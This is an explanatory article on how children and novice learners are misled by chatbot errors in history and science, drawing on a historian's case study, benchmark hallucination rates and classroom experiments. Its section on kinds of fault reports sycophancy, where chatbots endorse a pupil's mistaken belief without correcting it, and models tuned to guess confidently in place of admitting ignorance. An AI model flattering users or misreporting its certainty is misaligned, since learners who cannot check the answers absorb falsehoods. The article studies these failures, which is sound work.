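# How children and novices learn history and science from generative AI that is sometimes wrong

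## Learning from a source one cannot check

Generative AI systems produce text, pictures, sound or video on request. The best known are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. People of all ages use them to learn about history and science. Much of what the chatbots tell them is right, but some of it is false, and a novice, a person of any age who knows little about the subject, will have trouble telling which. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for a false statement that a model produces as fluently as a true one.

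In *The Presence of Absence*, a post on the Royal Historical Society's blog, the historian Lorna Waddington (2026) describes a run of such answers about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book published in Germany in 1938. Waddington wanted the exact publication date because a historian's reading of the book depends on where it falls among that year's events, such as the annexation of Austria and the November pogrom. ChatGPT's first answer gave Julius Streicher as the author, but he was the publisher, and Ernst Hiemer wrote the book. After Waddington pointed this out, ChatGPT corrected the name, and in the same session it produced a reference to the book in the diary of Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. Waddington looked up the entry and found that it was real. In a later session, ChatGPT's answer was that the diary contained no mention of the book. In a third session,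 it produced a link, presented as scholarship, to a neo-Nazi edition of the book on the Internet Archive, with a preface honouring Streicher as a martyr.

Catching each of these failures took different knowledge. A library catalogue would have settled the authorship, but only for someone with a reason to look, and Streicher did have a hand in the book, so the answer fits most of what a beginner might read next. The denial is worse because a student who began with the second session, without having seen the diary entry as Waddington had, would have ruled out Goebbels and looked no further. Waddington recognised the neo-Nazi edition only on opening the file, and someone who has never handled a scholarly edition has little to compare it with. Such failures, Waddington writes, are "visible only to the people who least need the tool". These sessions do not show how often such failures happen,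 because one historian chose which to report and chatbots handle this subject unusually badly.

### How a model produces a plausible falsehood

A language model, the part of a chatbot that writes, is trained to predict the next piece of a text, which is a word or part of a word. During training, software feeds it an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers when a prediction is off. The trained model can take any passage and give every possible next piece a probability. To answer a question, the system treats the question as the start of a text, picks a likely next piece, adds it to the end and repeats until the answer is complete. The answer can therefore sound plausible without being correct. EU Kids Online (2026), a report by a research network that surveys European children, gives much the same account and draws the same conclusion.

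No step in that loop checks whether the sentence is true. The model often produces true statements because they are common in its training text. Streicher's name probably appears near the title *Der Giftpilz* on many pages, perhaps more than Hiemer's does, which would make it a likely continuation after "written by", though this is only a guess at the cause. The loop also helps explain why the answers changed between sessions. Systems usually choose among the likely pieces with some randomness, and a new session often starts without the text of the old one, so the model may no longer have had Waddington's correction. Many chatbots now also search the web and feed the results to the model. This helps a good deal with facts that are easy to find, but a search can also return unreliable sources, such as a neo-Nazi edition of the book.

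The way models are scored can encourage them to guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a paper about testing what models know, follows earlier work by Kalai and colleagues in blaming tests that reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero. Any guess that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. If each wrong answer instead loses a point, a guess with probability *p* of being right is worth *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average, which is above zero only if *p* is more than one half. Developers who tune a model to do well on the first kind of test get a model that answers nearly everything.

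Image models reach a similar result in a different way. Many of them learn by removing visual noise that the training software has added to captioned pictures. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided at each step by the words of the request, until the result resembles pictures with such captions. A picture of a Viking made this way has a fair chance of showing horns on the helmet. Painters and costume designers have added horns since the nineteenth century, although archaeologists have never found a Viking helmet with them. The helmet will still look realistic, down to the dents in the metal. Models that describe pictures can make equally confident errors. One system that Waddington tried described an antisemitic German election poster in detail but presented its caricatures of Jewish politicians as idealised "Aryans". A visually impaired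 reader would have had only that description to rely on.

A person's fluency is at least weak evidence of knowledge, because people who don't know something tend to hesitate or speak vaguely, and keeping up a detailed false story takes effort. A language model does the same amount of work to produce a detailed, grammatical sentence whether the sentence is true or false.

### Four kinds of fault

When people think of AI errors, they usually think of outright invention. Waddington asked Gemini to analyse a passage from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, and the answer attributed it to *The Future of War* by the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart, dated it to 1932 and supplied matching historical context. In science, Jackson and colleagues illustrate their grading with a question about the heat in a ton of coal coke. The right answer is 24.8 million Btu (a unit of heat). Their sample wrong answer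 is 28.0 million, and their sample honest answer is that the exact value is uncertain without a reliable table. A novice would probably find the wrong answer more impressive than the honest one because it gives a precise figure.

Outdated knowledge was once true, or at least reasonable to believe. Models repeat it because their training text stops at some date and because old accounts can outnumber new ones. Writers long repeated a story that Richard III's bones had ended up in the River Soar, until archaeologists dug up his skeleton in Leicester in 2012. A model can still repeat the river story because so much text contains it. In March 2025, astronomers added 128 moons to Saturn's count, bringing it to 274. A model whose training text ends before then will give about 146 unless it searches the web.

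Misleading simplifications are harder to identify, because every sentence may be true. A child who learns that an assassination in Sarajevo caused the First World War has learned something but still doesn't know why Britain fought. Waddington's science example is an omission. In June 2025, four leading models gave well-organised explanations of effective forest management, but all four left out Indigenous practice, which mainstream environmental research documents at length. A newer model did the same in March 2026. When Waddington asked why, the systems apologised and added the missing material, but they explained the omission only when challenged again. A reader who looked up each sentence would not have found the problem without knowing that something was missing.

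A chatbot may also agree with the learner's own mistake, which researchers call sycophancy. If a pupil asks why people in the Middle Ages thought the Earth was flat, a sycophantic answer will explain the belief instead of pointing out that educated Europeans of the time knew the Earth was round. If a pupil writes that summer is warm because the Earth is closer to the Sun and asks for help with the next paragraph, a sycophantic chatbot will help without correcting the error. The Earth is farthest from the Sun in early July, and the tilt of its axis causes the seasons. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *Generative AI, the new Google?*, an article on the Italian part of the EU Kids Online research, a 17-year-old observes that the chatbot's errors sound convincing and that it very rarely contradicts the user. ChatGPT was right to accept Waddington's correction quickly, but it might well have done the same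 for a learner who wrongly changed Hiemer back to Streicher.

### What a novice can use instead

Learners usually check what they are told against their prior knowledge, meaning what they already knew about the subject before the lesson or conversation. A conflict between the two prompts doubt. Learners with no relevant knowledge have nothing to compare a new statement with, so they don't notice an error unless the model flags it. Unnoticed errors are common. In one experiment with a statistics chatbot, learners caught only about 15 percent of the errors that researchers had planted.

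A novice who cannot judge a statement can still judge its source, for example by its record. Psychologists call a child's habit of believing some sources more than others, such as those that were right before, selective trust, and they have run experiments on it with preschoolers. The danger is overtrust, or believing a source more than its accuracy warrants. Someone who accepts everything from a chatbot that is right nine times in ten overtrusts it.

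A source's track record is only a limited guide to whether its next answer is right. Waddington's check of the diary entry favoured ChatGPT, but the next session contradicted it. Accuracy also varies by subject. When Jackson and colleagues tested models in six fields, models from three companies took the top places, so a good record in science need not carry over to history.

Novices would need much less knowledge if chatbots were calibrated. A source is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80 percent of the answers it gives as 80 percent certain are true. A learner could then use the source's confidence to decide how much to trust each answer. But Waddington's *Der Giftpilz* answers all came with the same confidence, including the true one.

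A second source is the more dependable check, if it is independent. Four chatbots that all leave out the same body of forestry knowledge are not four independent sources. Asking the same chatbot again in a fresh session takes little effort and can reveal an error, because two contradictory answers cannot both be right. Even a complete beginner could have spotted a problem with Goebbels by asking twice. Agreement between sessions proves much less than contradiction does. Asking the chatbot to explain itself is also a poor check. ChatGPT refused to draw a German soldier from 1940 for Waddington but drew one from 1941. It explained that 1940 was more closely associated with Nazi ideology, even though Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

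That leaves the teacher, who can supply the missing knowledge. At the University of Leeds, Waddington runs a nine-week seminar strand in which students compare chatbot answers with the scholarship. Schools do not always work this way. A 15-year-old in Malta told EU Kids Online interviewers that a history teacher had set a task and recommended ChatGPT to anyone who did not understand something. The pupils who follow that advice are the least able to check the answer.

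### How many children use it, and for what

EU Kids Online surveyed 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 European countries between April and November 2025. In the month before the survey, 72 percent had used generative AI. The share rose from 45 percent of 9- and 10-year-olds to 86 percent of 15- and 16-year-olds. Excluding Czechia, national figures ranged from 40 percent in Ireland to 94 percent in Austria. The reported figure for Czechia is 100 percent in every age group, which is hard to believe. If it is wrong, the true averages are somewhat lower, especially for the youngest.

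The most common uses were for schoolwork. About 35 percent of all the children had used generative AI to summarise or explain a longer text, and 33 percent to write essays or stories for school. A quarter had asked it for recommendations on what to do, watch or buy, and 16 percent had used it to make images or videos. The survey did not separate history or science from other subjects.

Few children say they use generative AI because they trust it. In the six countries where children were asked why they used it, 12 percent of users said they trusted it more than other sources, while 43 percent said they wanted to save time. In Italy, according to Il Sole 24 Ore, 9 percent of those aged 9 to 12 cited trust, compared with 18 percent of those aged 13 to 16. EU Kids Online suggests, partly from interviews, that younger children may be more inclined to believe the answers. The Italian figures seem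 to conflict with this, but younger children may just tick fewer reasons of any kind.

The interviews, with 244 teenagers aged 13 to 17, are more worrying than the survey on this point. Many of the teenagers valued ChatGPT because they no longer had to compare several sources, as they did with a search engine, which means they save time by skipping the checking. More skilled children, however, reported comparing its answers with other sources.

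### How often the leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark based on the paper by Jackson and colleagues. The current version has 3,000 questions. Its headline "hallucination rate" is narrower than the name suggests: Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

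A rate of 50 percent means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not that half of all its answers are false.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026) puts the rate at 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (mid-November 2026) puts it at 59 percent for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol.

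The company also publishes a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Together with the hallucination rate, this is enough to work out roughly what happens on 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Wrong, as a share of right plus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |

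An expert might reasonably prefer Claude Opus 5.5, since it gives the most right answers and the expert can reject many of the wrong ones. A novice cannot tell the 17 wrong answers from the 65 right ones, and might do better with Argon, which leaves about half of the questions without a full answer.

These rates do not carry over to ordinary schoolwork. Jackson and colleagues designed the questions so that only an expert in the field would know the answer, and they warn against extending their groupings of models to questions of a different difficulty. For the current version, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy. The models also answer without web search, which a pupil's chatbot may well have. However, the original instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident. Pupils rarely include that instruction, which could make wrong answers more common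 in schoolwork.

Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind launched in November 2026, has questions closer to those a child would ask. It repeats simple questions with slight variations to see whether a model gets them right every time (Levytam, 2026, *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*). The best model scored 92.4 percent (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). This score does not give an error rate either, because a model can fall short on a question that it usually answers correctly. Children also may not use the models that score highest on such tests. Most of the teenagers whom EU Kids Online interviewed had the free versions of chatbots. Artificial Analysis, however, ran Claude Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models at their maximum effort settings, and Google had opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users.

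## A statistics tutor with planted errors

The harm a wrong answer does depends partly on whether the learner catches it. To measure whether learners catch errors, researchers have to know which answers are wrong, and the simplest way is to plant the errors themselves. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, did this with a tutor for introductory statistics.

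The researchers placed the chatbot in an online learning environment similar to Coursera's and programmed it to make specific factual errors about whatever topic the learner was studying. The 177 participants were college students and adult learners. They worked through practice problems and used the chatbot as much or as little as they liked. They could also use an online textbook and a search engine. A button under each chatbot response let them report a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage reports. Most of the published figures come from Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a press release from the university where the lead author, Tiffany Li, teaches.

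Errors were easier to catch under these conditions than in ordinary use. Participants could tell from the button and the bonus that some answers might be wrong, and they had a ready way to check them. Even so, learners had on average only about a 15 percent chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30 percent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 percent on the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors.

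The 15 percent figure includes only learners who reported errors, not those who doubted an answer and ignored it without reporting it. There were probably some of these learners, because accuracy was above 15 percent, which would be unlikely if only those who reported an error had solved the problem. The accuracy figures also don't show whether learners believed the wrong answers, because they had the chatbot during the practice problems and copying a wrong answer lowers the score either way. But Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors harmed learning outcomes and self-efficacy, which is a learner's belief in their own ability to do the work.

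The study was also quasi-experimental, which normally means that participants were not assigned to groups entirely at random. Li and colleagues used Bayesian causal inference to estimate the effect of the errors. Existing differences between the groups could still explain part of the gap, though they seem unlikely to explain all of a gap of 30 points or more.

People with less experience of chatbots and people whose first language was not English were less likely to report errors. Performance fell most among women and among people with less prior knowledge of statistics. The result for prior knowledge makes sense, since someone who half remembers the method can sometimes solve the problem despite the chatbot. The reason for the larger drop among women is unclear.

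### Why learners did not check

Participants could consult the textbook but mostly did not use it to check the chatbot's answers. According to Stevens News, one reason was that many checked an answer only when it seemed to conflict with what they already knew. This approach doesn't work for novices, who know too little to notice a conflict. A learner who already holds a misconception is even worse off, because a false answer that matches it will feel like confirmation and a true answer may look suspicious.

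Other participants assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did, especially when the topic was new to them. Those who trusted it less reported its errors more often. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), who tested hedging and shorter answers in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, also cite mental overload and a preference for short-term gains as causes.

Another reason learners don't check answers is that most checks find no error. If one answer in 20 is wrong, a learner who looks up every answer will confirm 19 correct ones for each error found. Skipping any single check usually does no harm, and the learner finds out only later, if at all, which answer needed checking.

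Telling people that chatbots make mistakes does not seem to be enough. A different team, Li, Liu and colleagues, studied 19 high-school students on a summer AI course in June 2025 for their draft paper *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*. All the students said they understood well that language models can produce inaccurate information, but their ability to explain hallucinations did not match what they did to guard against them. After a two-and-a-half-hour lesson, they took much more care with questions about current events, but their habits hardly changed when they had to find sources for an argument. Students who sign up for an AI course are unusual, but if anything one would expect them to check more than other teenagers.

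Tiffany Li advises keeping chatbots away from students who are learning a concept for the first time, and perhaps introducing them later, when students know the basics and are revising for a test. The history teacher in Malta did the opposite by recommending ChatGPT to pupils who did not understand the task.

### Faulty feedback that still taught

At the same conference in July 2025, another team presented a result that is hard to reconcile with this one. In *When LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, each of which did twelve mathematics problems on a tutoring platform. Three groups received feedback written by a language model. In the first, every piece of feedback was accurate; in the second, half of the pieces contained errors; and in the third, all of them did. The fourth group got no feedback.

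Learners answered the same questions before and after each lesson, and their learning gain was

average score after the lesson − average score before it.

The group with accurate feedback and the group with always-faulty feedback both gained significantly, and both gained more than the group with no feedback. Steinbach and colleagues report no significant gain for the half-faulty group.

They suggest that learners in the all-faulty group noticed the errors, spent longer on the feedback and thought harder as a result. Several findings fit this explanation. This group spent more time on the problems than learners who got no feedback, and was more confused. Learners rated the feedback as less accurate the more errors it contained, and those with more prior knowledge were better at recognising faulty feedback.

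The published abstract is inconsistent about whether learners found the faulty feedback useful. According to one sentence, the all-faulty group rated its feedback as more useful than the other two feedback groups rated theirs, but according to a later sentence, perceived usefulness fell as errors increased. The later sentence is probably correct, because Steinbach and colleagues use it to argue that learners' impressions are a poor guide to how much they learn, but neither sentence is reliable enough to draw conclusions from.

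Several differences between the experiments could explain why errors did so much damage in statistics and so little in mathematics, but the most important is probably how visible the errors were. Someone who gets faulty feedback on one problem after another has many chances to notice, and can then distrust all of it. When only half the feedback is faulty, learners can't ignore all of it without losing the correct half. This may be why the half-faulty group did not clearly gain, although with about 63 learners in each group (if the groups were equal) the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. Errors are even harder to notice in a chatbot that is right most of the time, so the all-faulty group's experience was the least like that of a pupil using ChatGPT.

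Mathematics also lets a learner test an answer without an outside source. If the feedback gives *x* = 6 as the solution to 3*x* + 5 = 20, the learner can put 6 back into the equation, get 23, and see the error. Statistics has calculations too, but many of its errors concern what a result means. For example, a tutor might make the common mistake of saying that a p-value of 0.03 means there is a 3 percent chance that the null hypothesis (the assumption that there is no real effect) is true. The p-value is the chance of getting data at least this extreme if the null hypothesis were true. Substitution won't expose this error, and a beginner could apply the wrong meaning consistently for weeks. Most statements in history can't be checked by calculation either, since nobody can work out from first principles who wrote a book.

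The kind of error matters as well. An explanation that reaches the wrong number may still teach a sound method. In an older experiment, reported in *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues gave some learners explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. These learners gained less than those who saw correct explanations but more than those who saw only the correct answer. Li and colleagues planted factual errors about the topic itself, which leave less that is worth learning. Kumar and colleagues also found, in a separate experiment, that explanations helped most when learners had tried the problem first. Feedback normally comes after an attempt, but the statistics learners could ask the chatbot at any point.

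The two studies also compared faulty help with different things. Steinbach and colleagues compared it with no feedback, and Li and colleagues compared it with a correct chatbot. Poor help can be better than none and still much worse than good help. This cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Steinbach and colleagues do not report that the all-faulty group gained less than the group with accurate feedback.

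Repeating the questions does not by itself explain the difference between the groups. People often do better on a question the second time, because they remember it or have thought about it in between, but the group without feedback had the same repetition and gained less. Because the questions were repeated, the results don't show whether the learners could have solved a new problem on the same topic. A learner who puzzled over faulty feedback for a long time may have improved on those particular questions and little else.

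The statistics experiment is probably the better guide to how novices learn from an ordinary chatbot, because its chatbot was wrong only some of the time and the learners decided when to ask and when to check.

### Students who had to judge each answer

Students seem to detect errors far better when judging the answer is their whole task. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, first tested GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, on screenshots of standard multiple-choice questions in introductory physics. They ran each question 100 times. The model chose the right answer in 76 percent of runs on 20 mechanics questions and in 57 percent on 26 questions about electricity and magnetism. It got 11 of the mechanics questions right every time and three wrong every time. On two of those three, it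 picked the same wrong option in all 100 runs. Asking the chatbot again can expose an error that changes from run to run, but it would not have exposed these two.

The researchers then showed 38 engineering students four of the model's solutions, two right and two wrong. All had taken or were taking a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism. They marked each solution as correct or incorrect and indicated how confident they were.

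| Solution shown | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Electricity and magnetism, wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Mechanics, right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism, right | 26 | 12 |

Overall, the students accepted wrong solutions 7.9 percent of the time and rejected right ones 21.1 percent of the time. (One sentence in the paper's results reverses this, but the counts are clear.) So they caught about 92 percent of the errors, compared with 15 percent in the statistics experiment. They had studied the subject, they knew that each solution might be wrong, and their only task was to judge it. Their suspicion also led them to reject about a fifth of the correct solutions. The survey included only two wrong solutions, so the 92 percent could easily have been quite different with other questions.

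Deutsch and Oca also found that students who used AI more often scored lower (a rank correlation of −0.36), which they describe as worse detection of hallucinations. But the score counted correct judgments across all four solutions, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of right answers, so the frequent users may instead have been worse at recognising good solutions. Students who felt more confident about detecting hallucinations also tended to score lower, but that result was weaker and could be chance.

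### Giving up a right answer

A learner can also lose something they already had. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) taught 318 university students either basic Python programming or game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices. None had studied their subject before, but all had the background it required. Two thirds, chosen at random, could use GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for everything except the final exam.

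GPT-4o was nearly always right on the Python assignment and the easy game-theory questions, but much less reliable on game-theory questions of medium difficulty. When it gave a wrong answer in game theory, students often corrected it on easy questions but much less often on medium and hard ones. Even on the easy questions, most corrections matched a later, correct answer from GPT-4o. On the hard questions, students almost never corrected an error without such an answer.

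Yi and colleagues show the record of one student who entered a correct game-theory answer, asked GPT-4o, got a wrong suggestion and changed the answer to match it. They give no figure for how often this happened, so the record is only an illustration.

Students relied on the model more as they went along. On the first game-theory problem, roughly a third took an answer from GPT-4o before making a real attempt, and on the last problem more than 80 percent did. The experiment may have encouraged this, because students had 20 minutes for four problems of increasing difficulty and the bonus rewarded speed as well as accuracy. But homework also comes with time pressure, so students probably do the same outside the experiment.

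Yi and colleagues classed 24 of the 158 game-theory students with access to GPT-4o as correcting its errors and seven as checking its answers. Students who tried problems first, checked answers or corrected errors did better in the exam, while those who mostly copied did little better than students without the model. Students weren't randomly assigned these habits, so better students may simply have had better habits. In game theory, students were 16 percentage points more likely to work in one of these more active ways for each step up a three-level scale of prior knowledge. Across the two courses, students who had used GPT-4o ended up less worried about inaccurate answers than the control group.

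Newer models did better when Yi and colleagues ran ten of them on the same assignments, most clearly on the harder game-theory questions. A student today would encounter fewer of these particular errors.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Before learners can look something up, they have to recognise that they do not know it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how the availability of an AI answer affects that recognition. They ran five online experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone was asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers wanted the AI to be wrong, so they chose details that rarely appear in online text. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got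 almost all of its answers wrong, so any reliance on it could not be explained as sensible use of a reliable tool.

In one experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 44 percent of the questions, by writing "I don't know" or leaving the box blank, while those who could ask the AI declined 3 percent. Across the groups with no money at stake, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5 percent to 9.2 percent. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average rose from about 30 to about 76 out of 100.

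The fall in correct answers is the most telling of these results. If people had used the AI only when they had no idea, its errors would have replaced blanks and bad guesses, and the number of correct answers would have stayed about the same. It fell by two thirds, so many participants must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. This is firmer evidence than the case of the single game-theory student because it compares randomly assigned groups.

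Three of the experiments also paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, while declining to answer neither earned nor lost money. Under this rule, as under the stricter kind of test for models, a guess is worth making only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. The payments helped participants with AI a little. In the experiment that reminded people of the payments before every question, paid participants with AI consulted it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants. They declined to answer 8 percent of the time instead of 2 percent, and got 16 percent right instead of 11. But the paid group without AI declined 41 percent of the time and got 27 percent right. If these percentages all count the full six questions, the paid group with AI lost about 6 cents a question on average, and the paid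 group without it lost about half a cent.

In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question, much as AI summaries now appear above search results. The share of questions that unpaid participants declined to answer fell from 35 percent to 1 percent. The AI's answers therefore remove doubt even when people haven't chosen to consult it.

Remembering a film differs from learning a subject, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not test what anyone believed afterwards. They also note that nobody knows whether an AI that was usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much. It probably would, since people have more reason to accept an answer from an AI with a good record. Capraro was interviewed in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. He is particularly concerned about children, who grow up with these systems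 before they have learned to think critically, but none of the five experiments was designed to test them.

### How many errors get through

The number of errors that a learner takes in without noticing depends on how many there are and how many the learner catches:

unnoticed errors = answers × share that are wrong × (1 − share of errors caught).

Suppose a learner reads 100 answers, 5 percent of them are wrong, and the learner catches 15 percent of the errors. The learner then misses 100 × 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25 errors on average. The 15 percent comes from the statistics experiment, but the 5 percent is just a round number, so this is an illustration and not an estimate for any real chatbot. If errors occur independently, a learner who reads 20 answers at these rates has about a 58 percent chance of missing at least one error.

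The other rows of the table change the accuracy, the checking or the amount of use. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Case | Answers read | Wrong | Share of errors caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 5 | 15% | 4.25 |
| More accurate, same checking | 100 | 2 | 15% | 1.70 |
| More accurate, no checking | 100 | 2 | 0% | 2.00 |
| Less accurate, careful checking | 100 | 10 | 60% | 4.00 |
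| More accurate, little checking, three times the use | 300 | 6 | 5% | 5.70 |

A novice who catches 15 percent of errors is nearly always better off with a more accurate chatbot. Even if such a learner stops checking altogether, unnoticed errors rise by at most 18 percent, so cutting the error rate from 5 percent to below 4.25 percent more than makes up for it. A careful checker can lose more by relaxing. Someone who catches 60 percent of the errors from a chatbot that is wrong 10 percent of the time misses four errors per 100 answers. If they switch to a chatbot that is wrong half as often but then catch only 15 percent of its errors, they miss slightly more than before.

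Heavier use can also cancel the gain from a better chatbot. A learner who trusts it enough to ask three times as many questions, and rarely checks the answers, ends up with more false beliefs than at the start, though also with far more true ones.

The share of errors that learners catch will probably fall as models improve, even if learners check as much as ever. Errors on easy questions are likely to disappear first, and students in the game-theory experiment were best at correcting those.

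The formula also leaves out the right answers that a suspicious learner rejects. At the engineering students' rates, a learner who read 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones would accept only about 0.4 of the wrong ones but would reject about 20 of the right ones. Being this suspicious is worthwhile if the learner then looks those 20 up, but not if they just move on.

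## Teenagers using ChatGPT for school science

If a teenager's question to a chatbot leaves out what the homework is about, the answer may be true and still not solve the problem. The planted-error experiment with adults dealt only with wrong answers. In school science, students get both wrong answers and true but unhelpful ones, and a study can easily confuse the two.

Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues gave 63 French students aged 14 and 15 an hour to solve six science problems with ChatGPT (*Investigating Middle School Students' Question-Asking and Answer-Evaluation Skills When Using ChatGPT*, first posted May 2025, revised March 2026). The students used ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from 2022 and is much weaker than the models students can use now.

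### Six problems on paper

The researchers handed out the problems on paper so that students could not paste them into the chat. They also put some of the necessary information in a picture, which students had to describe to ChatGPT. Each problem came with a suggested question. Half of the suggestions were good, and the other half left out context that ChatGPT needed. Students could use the suggestion or write their own question, then ask as many more as they liked.

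One problem asked students to use rock layers to work out which fossils in a picture were the oldest. The poor suggestion was "What are the oldest fossils?" ChatGPT didn't have the picture, so it could only talk about fossils in general. The good suggestion asked how deep in the layers the oldest fossils lie. A satisfactory answer was that they are in the deepest layer, which is enough to identify them in the picture.

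Before starting each problem, students rated how confident they were that they already knew the solution. They then judged the suggested question and rated each of ChatGPT's answers from 1 (no use for this problem) to 3 (exactly what it needs). Finally, they wrote a solution of up to three sentences in their own words. The researchers marked both ChatGPT's answers and the students' solutions as satisfactory or not.

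To measure whether students could tell good from poor, Abdelghani and colleagues used a standard index called *d′*:

*d′* = *z*(share of good items judged good) − *z*(share of poor items judged good).

Here *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. A student who cannot tell good from poor scores zero, and one who approves two of three good questions and one of three poor ones scores about 0.86. Students averaged 0.19 for the suggested questions and 0.07 for ChatGPT's answers. Neither average was reliably above zero, although scores varied a lot between students.

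Students who wrote their own questions got satisfactory answers more often than those who used the poor suggestions, but less often than those who used the good ones. Their final solutions were right 51 percent of the time. One caption in the paper labels this chance level, which is misleading because guessing would not produce a correct written explanation half the time. The study had no group working from a textbook or a search engine, so it does not show whether ChatGPT helped or hurt.

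According to the paper's abstract, explanations stayed weak even in areas where students reported strong prior knowledge. The detailed results support a narrower claim, that students who were confident they knew the solution still often failed to recognise an unsatisfactory answer from ChatGPT. Confidence is also a poor measure of knowledge, and in the mathematics experiment with faulty feedback, learners who knew more were better at spotting the faults.

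Students' ratings of their own AI skills were also a poor guide to how well they judged questions. Those who reported knowing more about generative AI and using it more were slightly worse at telling good questions from poor ones (a correlation of −0.30).

### False answers and unhelpful ones

Abdelghani and colleagues give two examples of answers to the fossil problem that they would mark as unsatisfactory. One puts the oldest fossils at a depth of 50 kilometres, which is false because rock that deep is far too hot to preserve fossils. The other puts them several metres or tens of metres down, depending on their age and the history of the region, which is vague but true of many places. Both answers score zero, although a student who believes the first learns something false about the Earth and one who believes the second just learns very little.

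The study therefore cannot show how often students believed something false. It also counts a rating of 2, which means "general or incomplete", as accepting the answer. A student who correctly saw that an answer was too general could still count as fooled. Confident students may have done no better partly because someone who knows about fossils may approve a true statement about them without asking whether it solves Yara's problem.

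Unhelpful answers were probably the more common failure. When the researchers tried the poor suggestions beforehand, ChatGPT's explanations were generic, incomplete or circular. Students who were better at recognising a good question also tended to get more satisfactory answers (a correlation of 0.86). But a well-worded question may not always have been enough. Both of the unsatisfactory fossil answers give a depth, so they may well have been replies to the good question.

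*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students using ChatGPT on quiz problems, counts the two failures separately. In 13 of about 315 attempts, students followed an incorrect answer and got the problem wrong. The paper's table lists only one attempt in which they followed a correct but irrelevant answer. A note below the table gives 46, which is the count for a different category and probably a mistake. Quiz problems usually contain all the information needed to solve them, so a badly worded request may matter less in this study than in the French one.

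Correcting a false answer takes an outside source, because the same chatbot may well repeat the error. When an answer is vague, asking the same chatbot a more specific question is often enough, but the French students rarely did this. The first version of the paper reports that they followed up only 8 percent of unsatisfactory answers. The revision gives 31.8 percent, apparently because it counts something else (7 of 22 follow-up questions).

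### What students say they check

For *From initial trust to critical reconstruction*, Zhou (2026) interviewed 21 students aged 15 to 18 at two upper secondary schools in a city in southwest China between April and June 2025. All of them had used generative AI for science for at least three months. They did not all use the same chatbot, and one student mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot.

Sixteen of the 21 students said they had at first trusted answers because the answers sounded fluent and technical. All 21 described comparing an answer with what they already knew. Seventeen also used outside sources, mostly when they could not judge an answer themselves or when the work mattered more. They usually tried the textbook first, then reputable websites, then a teacher or a strong classmate.

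One student described using the first check successfully on a chatbot's explanation of photosynthesis. Photosynthesis has two stages. In the light-dependent reactions, a plant uses sunlight to split water, which releases oxygen and stores energy in carrier molecules. In the light-independent reactions, it uses that energy to build sugar from carbon dioxide. The chatbot reversed the two stages and mixed up their inputs and outputs. The student had memorised the whole process from the textbook and saw the mistake immediately, without looking anything up.

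A student new to photosynthesis would have had as little reason to doubt this explanation as the statistics learners had to doubt their chatbot. If students open the textbook only when they doubt an answer, this student would not open it. Another student told Zhou something similar about physics, saying that when a concept is completely new to students, a fluent explanation with the right terms is enough to convince them.

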